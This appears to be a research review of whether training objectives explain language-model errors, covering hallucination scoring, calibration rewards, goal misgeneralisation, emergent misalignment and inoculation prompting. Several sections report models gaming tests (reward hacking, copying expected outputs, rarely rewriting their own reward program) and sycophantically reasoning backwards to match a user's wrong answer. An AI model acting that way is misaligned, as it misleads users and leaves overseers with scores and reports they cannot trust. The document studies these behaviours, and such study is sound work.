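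Kalai and colleagues think it is important to state the threshold in the question. If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a cautious model outscores a bold one only if the penalty turns out to be high. If the penalty is stated, the same model can do best at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough, which they call behavioural calibration. Researchers can test for it without asking the model for a probability, by changing the threshold and checking whether its errors and abstentions change accordingly. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalties added to benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench, rather than to separate hallucination tests.

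*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Adam Kalai, describes a test of this idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four models abstained more often when the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining. Their parameters hadn't changed, so at least some of their guessing depended on the instructions and was not fixed by training.

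The test also included a simple method for reducing hallucination, which asks a model each question twice, keeps the first answer if the two agree, and otherwise returns "I don't know". The method reduced hallucinations but also discarded some right answers. It improved the models' net scores when the prompt included the scoring rule and lowered them when it didn't. According to the notes, Anthropic used a net score in 2026 that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Under that rule, guessing still raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which would be too low a threshold for a question about an elevator's load limit.

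Developers can build the same incentive into training. Adding t/(1 − t) to all three scores and multiplying by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, without changing which choice is best. A penalty of 3 points for errors therefore sets the same threshold as a reward of 0.75 for saying "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained several models with rewards of this kind. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, and changing the size of the reward shifted the balance between wrong answers and accuracy. This supports the incentive explanation more directly than benchmark scores do, because the researchers varied the reward.

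### Rewards for stated confidence

A model can also give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and used the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the stated confidence was 0.9, but only 0.01 if it was 0.1.

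If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, where the reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove that other scoring rules also work if the penalty is bounded.

The logarithm used in cross-entropy is unbounded and can fail here. With natural logarithms, the best expected reward would be

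p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this is −0.07. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. A model could therefore score higher by deliberately answering wrong than by trying to be right.

Damani and colleagues compared the two rewards by training Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack information. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

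| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. The binary reward also reduced calibration error on the training task, from 0.53 to 0.37, which would be unexpected if binary rewards simply caused overconfidence.

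After binary training, the model seems to have claimed near-certainty almost every time. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error equal to its error rate, and this model's error rates of 37% on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the other tests match its calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46. Its confidence also did not help predict which answers were right. Its calibration on HotpotQA seems to have improved only because it got more answers right.

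The model did not state its confidence during training with the binary reward, so the reward neither favoured these claims nor affected the confidence the model would state later. This error comes from a missing training signal, whereas guessing instead of abstaining is an error that scores well.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict whether the first one's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, not much worse than with the new reward, but this method requires running two models. *RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts the Brier score, and it has the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

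Under the reward with the Brier score, a model still never scores higher by staying silent than by answering. If it doesn't know someone's birthday, the highest-scoring response is a specific date with a confidence of about 0.3%. Kalai and colleagues point out that such answers sound unnatural, and a user might prefer a plain "I don't know".

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The incentive explanation implies that models would hallucinate much less if training and tests stopped rewarding guesses. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) doubt that incentives are the whole problem. A model's confidence may match its overall accuracy without indicating which of its answers are wrong.

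A model that is right 60% of the time and 60% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it answers every question and gets 40% wrong, but raising the threshold to 75% makes it abstain on every question, including those it would have answered correctly. Because its confidence is the same for every answer, no penalty can make it keep the right answers and drop the wrong ones.

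Real models fall between this case and perfect separation. A common measure of this separation is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Yona and colleagues report that published values for realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a value of 0.71 and good calibration, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. At 0.85 the loss would be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

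The experiment by Damani and colleagues fits this argument. Their reward lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03, but raised the separation measure only from 0.54 in the base model to 0.69. Changing the objective made the model's confidence accurate on average, but did much less to identify individual errors.

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models lack the information needed for much better separation. They note that researchers have trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules, but that this ability did not transfer to hallucinations. Others think that models represent whether a statement is true, and that better methods could extract this information. The published values can't show which view is right, because they come only from the methods tried so far. But they make it unlikely that changing the marking rule alone would remove most hallucinations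 without losing many useful answers.

A model could express its doubt in words instead of choosing between answering and abstaining. Yona and colleagues want those words to match how consistently the model repeats the same answer when asked again. This requires information about the model, but not about whether its answer is true. A model that always gives the same wrong answer would still state it confidently, and they accept that only better knowledge can fix such mistakes.

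Yona and colleagues propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations. This would lower the count without making any answer more accurate, so the benefit depends on whether users pay attention to the doubts a model expresses. One objection is that users prefer decisive answers, so preference training would also discourage hedging. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can flag a single doubtful date or line of code without hedging the whole answer. This is hard to teach because a fixed set of example answers soon stops matching what the model knows. For example, an "I don't know" written for one version of a model becomes false once a later version has learned the fact.

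### Why reasoning gets longer

Training on checkable answers often makes a model's reasoning much longer. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that the answers of an early version of DeepSeek-R1 grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens during training, while its accuracy rose. The company took this as a sign that the model had learned to spend more time thinking. On this view, writing more steps lets the model do more computation before it gives its final answer. The binary reward does not depend on length, so answers would grow only as far as the extra steps helped.

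*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes part of the growth in answer length to the training formula. The original group-average algorithm divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the number of tokens in the answer. If a wrong answer scores −1 relative to its group, each token gets −0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 when it has 1,000. To follow the average reward exactly, training would have to apply the full −1 to every token, regardless of the answer's length. Dividing by length therefore discourages long wrong answers too weakly compared with short ones.

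Among right answers, training instead favours short ones, because a score of +1 gives each token +0.01 in a short answer and +0.001 in a long one. The formula should therefore make wrong answers grow more than right ones. Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with another scaling step, and called the result Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Both versions used the same reward, so much of the length of the wrong answers came from how the algorithm calculated its updates.

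Dang, Huang and Chen (2025) propose another cause in *Internal Bias in Reasoning Models leads to Overthinking*. They argue that a model forms a guess as soon as it reads a question, and keeps rechecking its work if its reasoning leads to a different answer. When they hid the question from the model after it had begun to reason, its reasoning shrank by roughly a third to a half, usually with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that much of the rechecking was unnecessary.

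These explanations predict different patterns. If the extra steps are useful computation, length should increase with difficulty, and cutting the reasoning short should lower accuracy. If the extra steps come from a conflict with an early guess, then among equally difficult problems, reasoning should be longest where the guess was wrong. OpenAI's o1 tends to write more when decoding improbable messages, which fits both explanations because such messages are harder for it and less likely to match a first guess. All the proposed causes could operate in the same model, and the experiments on the formula and on early guesses show only that some of the length is avoidable.

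Longer reasoning may also encourage guessing. Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning increased hallucinations or made models worse at abstaining. They suggest that training rewards models for continuing to reason until they reach an answer, so a model may justify a wrong answer when it should abstain.

### Gamed tests

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend, such as by writing a program that passes every test without solving the general problem. Guessing is a milder case because a lucky guess is at least correct, whereas reward hacking can earn full marks for work that is wrong.

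The formula for the best possible solution implies that reward hacking should be most common on tasks that a model can't yet do honestly. Suppose a model uses a trick that always passes the check in 1% of its attempts, and its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, training would raise the share of attempts that use the trick to only about 5%, because it also makes successful honest attempts more likely. If honest attempts never passed, the share would rise to 99.6%. Without a KL penalty, the objective scores a trick and an honest solution equally if both always pass.

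Measured rates of gaming vary widely. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger, more general set. In many of the research tasks, the model could see how the scoring worked, which may account for much of the difference. These figures include only the cases reviewers noticed, so the true rates could be higher.

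Reward hacking has since become common enough to make some measurements of ability hard to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider these figures robust. The gap shows how strongly cheating can affect a test score, but not whether training on checkable answers taught the model to cheat. Researchers would need to measure cheating in the same model before and after that training to find out.

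## Cases where the objective does not settle the behaviour

Two systems can earn the same score in training and behave very differently afterwards. Researchers have also changed how a language model behaves without changing the reward or the answers it learned from. Both findings make it harder to explain an error by the objective. The earliest clear examples come from simple video games, where the reward is so easy to state that its wording cannot explain the behaviour.

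### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to play CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the player usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified.

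A player that seeks the coin and a player that runs to the right both earn 10 on every training level they complete, so the reward does not favour either. Suppose instead that 2% of the training levels have a randomly placed coin, and that the player that runs to the right picks up half of those coins by accident. It then averages 9.9, while the coin-seeker still averages 10. In the experiment, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the error. Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough to make the player collect them anywhere.

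Calling this a wrong goal requires some way to tell it from plain incompetence. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a player takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and the second over fixed rules of behaviour d with no goal, and η is the prior probability of each. A player has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but p_agent is larger than p_device. In a small grid, a player that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% chance of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck after starting from a new square had a 7% chance. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and sensible values of η are hard to choose.

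Equal scores don't explain all the errors. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, at random within a region in the upper right corner. The player kept heading for the corner even though this no longer led exactly to the cheese, and stopped relying on location only when the region was quite large. In another game, the player was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, it was tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests, where it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues suggest that players may learn such substitute goals because these are simpler than the real goal or give more frequent feedback.

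A single system can even learn two different substitutes for the same reward. The CoinRun player had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases instead of stopping where the critic's estimate was highest.

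The objective still accounts for the player's skill at avoiding obstacles, and it rules out every strategy that rarely reaches the end of a level. Which of the remaining strategies the player learns depends on the training levels, the network and the learning method. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a player trained with a different method, which continued to learn on the changed levels without any reward information from them, went for the coin. Sometimes training doesn't establish a correct choice. Langosco and colleagues trained a player to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, though nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered.

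The same ambiguity arises in language models. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B, a small chat model, on mathematics problems for which the user had already proposed a solution. The training answers praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the problem. Every proposed solution was right, so a model could give the same confirmation by checking the solution or by simply agreeing with the user. After training, the model also confirmed wrong solutions. An explanation based on the objective could predict only that the model might learn to agree rather than check.

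### Reward and what a model pursues

A more general argument comes from the AI safety researcher Alex Turner. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that training a system on a reward makes it seek that reward. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an answer y to a prompt x changes the parameters θ by

Δθ ∝ A · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here A is the answer's reward minus the average, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make y more probable. If A is positive, the update strengthens whatever led the model to write y. For example, if a program passes its tests because the model copied the expected outputs into it, training makes copying more likely. This happens even if the model did not aim at a high A or represent A at all.

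Turner describes a hypothetical "reward optimizer" that, if it had to choose between doing the task and getting the reward, would reliably choose the reward. One rewarded for eating pizza, for example, would give up the pizza to get the reward. He argues that training doesn't generally produce such systems. He later added that this argument concerns methods that adjust behaviour directly, such as PPO, a standard algorithm for training language models on rewards.

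Some critics say that reward hacking proves language models pursue reward. Turner replies that a model which copies expected outputs has found an unintended way to do the task, whereas a reward optimizer would interfere with the reward itself. Anthropic researchers tried to lead a version of Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward program, and it did so in well under 1% of trials. This supports Turner, but rewriting the program is only one way to seek reward. A model will often write the same code whether it is pursuing reward or trying to pass the tests. Even when it mentions "reward" in its chain of thought, it may be using the word loosely to mean doing well.

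Turner has withdrawn one of his original arguments, that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet have a concept of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward could occur and training could strengthen them.

The disagreement partly depends on the meaning of "goal". *Two notions of a goal* separates target states, which guide what an agent does, from success metrics, which measure how well it did. Once training ends, the metric no longer changes the model, and only the target states the model has acquired affect its actions. The usual explanation of flattery needs only a success metric, because if raters approve of flattering answers, training makes those answers more common whether or not the model seeks approval. Turner's argument counts against the further inference that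 a model shaped by approval will do whatever wins approval in a new situation.

### The character behind the text

Another alternative attributes a model's errors to the writer or character it is imitating. In September 2022, a writer known as janus argued that models like GPT-3 are simulators, and that the characters in their text are what they simulate. Theorists had instead expected advanced AI to be an agent pursuing its own goal, a genie following orders or an oracle answering questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators*, which summarised janus's view for a wider audience, retells the story of a user who got a poor answer, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a good one. The model could have given a better answer the first time, but the prompt suggested a character who would give a poor one.

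This follows quite directly from next-word prediction. A model that does not know who wrote a text should average over the possible writers w:

p(next word | text) = Σ p(w | text) · p(next word | text, w)

Suppose a question about health has an 80% chance of coming from a page by a careless writer and a 20% chance of coming from a page by an expert. The careless writer repeats a certain misconception 60% of the time, and the expert repeats it 5% of the time. A model that predicts well gives the misconception a probability of 49%. If the prompt raises the chance of an expert to 90%, the probability falls to 10.5%. The prompts that made GPT-3 more or less truthful may have worked this way. For base models, the character view adds detail to the explanation from the objective and isn't an alternative to it.

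In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues extended the idea to chatbots, which they described as playing a role. In one of their examples, a chatbot playing twenty questions claims to have thought of an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. A person who did this would be lying about having chosen an object, whereas the chatbot has only continued to play the part of someone who had chosen one.

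The character view is weak because almost any text could have come from some character. It can explain a rude answer as imitation of a rude person and a polite answer as imitation of a polite one. Some errors also don't seem to depend on the character. A model that has learned a fact in only one direction will fail to reverse it whether it plays an expert or a novice. Researchers can test the character view when they can influence which character a training example suggests while keeping the text of the answer the same.

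### Insecure code with and without a reason

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python, to which the assistant replied with insecure code and no warning. Although the training examples were all about programming, the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. About 20% of its answers to a set of open questions were malicious or harmful, and 65% were when the prompts resembled programming tasks. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the experiment.

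They also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these sets did not give broadly harmful answers.

For each example, fine-tuning lowers −log p(y | x), where y is the assistant's answer and x is the user's request. The two insecure-code datasets used the same loss and the same answers, so neither cross-entropy nor training to write insecure code can by itself explain the difference in behaviour. The requests differed, which changed what the answers suggested about their writer. Supplying faulty code without being asked suggests carelessness or malice, whereas supplying it to a teacher who requested it suggests helpfulness.

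Dubiński and colleagues found that the educational request did not completely remove the effect. They repeated the training with GPT-4.1, then asked the open questions with and without a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. The model gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time with the note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code gave almost no harmful answers in either case, so the note alone wasn't responsible. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%.

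Mixing in ordinary chat hid the effect in a similar way. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were harmful, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the system prompt told it to write each answer as a Python string. Changing the training data can therefore limit where a behaviour appears without removing it, and a test with only ordinary questions can't distinguish a limited behaviour from a removed one.

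Training on harmless answers can also produce emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some emergent misalignment, whereas training on popular tastes did not. It is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this from the loss formula. The character view makes the result a little easier to predict, since unpopular tastes may suggest a writer who is hostile to people in general, but the researchers did not predict it that way.

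### Permission to cheat

Both papers called *Inoculation Prompting* test a simple method for controlling what a model learns. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for an unwanted behaviour, leaves the training answers unchanged, and omits the instruction when people use the model. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once the line was removed.

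Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They trained Qwen-2-7B, a base model, on programs that passed a visible test by copying its expected result. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the trained model cheated less and solved more problems than a model trained without the request. With two of the four instructions, the model programmed better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so a mismatch between training and test prompts isn't enough to explain the result.

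Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the answers less surprising. For a single choice between words, cross-entropy pushes up the correct word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that word. If a Spanish word has a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 90%, the push is only 0.1, so there is much less pressure to change the model in ways that carry over to other prompts. This explanation relies on the objective, but also on what the model would have written before training.

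Anthropic researchers tested a similar instruction in reinforcement learning. According to Dubiński and colleagues, they reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways, and that telling the models during training that cheating was allowed reduced this wider misalignment by 75–90%. Cheating earned the same reward whether or not it was allowed. This comparison is less controlled than the one with insecure code, because in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers it is trained on, so the instruction may have changed those answers.

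The model's behaviour also depends on whether later prompts include anything like the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. They then asked the models open questions about other subjects, with the same instruction included.

| Model | Source of the wrong answers | Harmful answers with the instruction |
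|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Another model, reasoning included | 3.1% |

The lower rates for a model's own answers and for answers with reasoning may partly explain Anthropic's better results, because its training used both. But Dubiński and colleagues used only fine-tuning, so the same triggers may not exist in models trained with Anthropic's method. In Anthropic's tests, later safety training removed the misalignment on chat-like questions, while up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model carried out tasks on its own.

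### Looking inside the model

If the same objective can lead to different behaviour, it may help to look at what the model has learned. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced part of the process that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model, answers a question. According to *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, they found features, or components of the model's internal state, that respond to known names and suppress the model's default response, which is to say that it doesn't know. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations happen when this suppression goes wrong, for example when a name is familiar but the fact in question is not.

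Other researchers found similar directions in a base model's internal states and used them to control the chat model built from it. Pushing the state one way made the chat model refuse questions about people it knew, and pushing it the other way made it invent facts about people it didn't. Next-word prediction had apparently taught the model to distinguish known names from unknown ones, and post-training then connected this distinction to refusal. This shows how the training objectives took effect, but it also adds a prediction about where errors occur. If faulty suppression is the cause, false answers should cluster around half-familiar names, whereas if marking rules alone caused guessing, we would expect models to guess wherever abstaining earned nothing.

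A second example from Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns agreement with the user. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model can't work out this cosine directly, so it worked backwards from 4 and claimed that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, its reasoning changed to match. It did not work backwards with the square root of 0.64, which it could calculate. Runjin Chen and colleagues reported in the same year that they could measure a direction for sycophancy in a model's internal states and make the model more or less sycophantic by shifting those states along it. Neither result shows which stage of training taught the model to agree. It could have learned the same mechanism from raters' approval, from imitating conversations or from the contrast between two models'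 answers.

Internal evidence is more decisive when two explanations predict different contents inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the character that insecure code was supposed to evoke. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Of 2.1 million features, one they call the toxic persona controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

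Wang and colleagues explain this through the loss. A model learns many characters from existing text, and strengthening a malicious one makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. That character is also associated with crime, cruelty and lies, so these become more likely too. This explanation uses the mechanism as well as the objective, because the objective accounts only for why the character grew stronger. The effects that nobody had trained come from the text that formed the character.

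### Stories after the fact

Biologists have had a similar argument about natural selection. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised the habit of dividing an organism into separate traits and finding a purpose for each one. Their best-known example was the spandrel, a tapering triangular space that is a by-product of mounting a dome on round arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the builders had wanted the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists tended to replace it with another, without asking whether the trait had a purpose at all.

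The teleological approach could go wrong in the same way, since raters' tastes can be used to explain both long answers and short ones. Emergent misalignment resembles a spandrel, because the model came to praise Nazis even though its training examples contained no such praise to reinforce. The CoinRun player's habit of running to the right is a less clear case, because it helped the player earn its reward, but only because the coins happened to be on the right.

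Gould and Lewontin accepted that natural selection explains many traits, and their criticism leaves open the possibility that training objectives explain some errors. Researchers who study language models have two advantages over biologists. They usually know the training formula exactly, whereas a biologist has to infer what selection favoured in the past. They can also test an explanation by training the model again under different conditions, if it is small enough.

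### Four tests

The most direct test changes only the objective. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on requests for code and for health, legal and car advice, using one automatic grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the models increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions, but a version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned under the same reward. This kind of experiment can show that the objective makes a difference for a particular starting model, but not that it accounts for a fixed share of the misalignment.

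Researchers can also keep the objective and change the data, as in the experiments with randomly placed coins and educational requests. The two are hard to separate completely, because a loss is an average over the training data, and changing the data changes the quantity being minimised. "The objective caused this error" may mean that the formula would produce the error on almost any data, or only that it did so on the data the developers used. Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun fits the second meaning, since a small change to the levels mostly prevents it.

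If retraining is too expensive, one can compare checkpoints, saved versions of a model from different points in its training, to see when an error appears. However, a new stage often brings a new objective and new data together. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, changed several things at once. Behaviour can also lag behind what the model has learned. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the training examples were bad, but harmful answers appeared only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Recovery can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a similar model on 10,000 ordinary conversations and got almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions, but about ten times as many, 0.41%, when the prompt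 resembled a programming task.

The last test is to predict a result before seeing it, preferably one that rival explanations would not predict. Wichers and colleagues expected that the more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it would protect the model. In four of their five cases, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The prediction failed in the fifth because none of the instructions affected the base model before training, as it had not learned to follow instructions. Small changes of wording also mattered more than the theory suggests. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy well, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was far less effective.

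Tan and colleagues tested the same idea with an instruction whose meaning they had taught the model themselves. They first trained a small model on the facts that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" in the prompt. If an instruction works by making a behaviour less surprising, the Bob prompt should keep the model from learning to answer in Spanish, and the Alice prompt should keep it from learning to write in capitals. The Bob prompt worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. The Alice prompt had a weaker effect, and the theory does not explain why.
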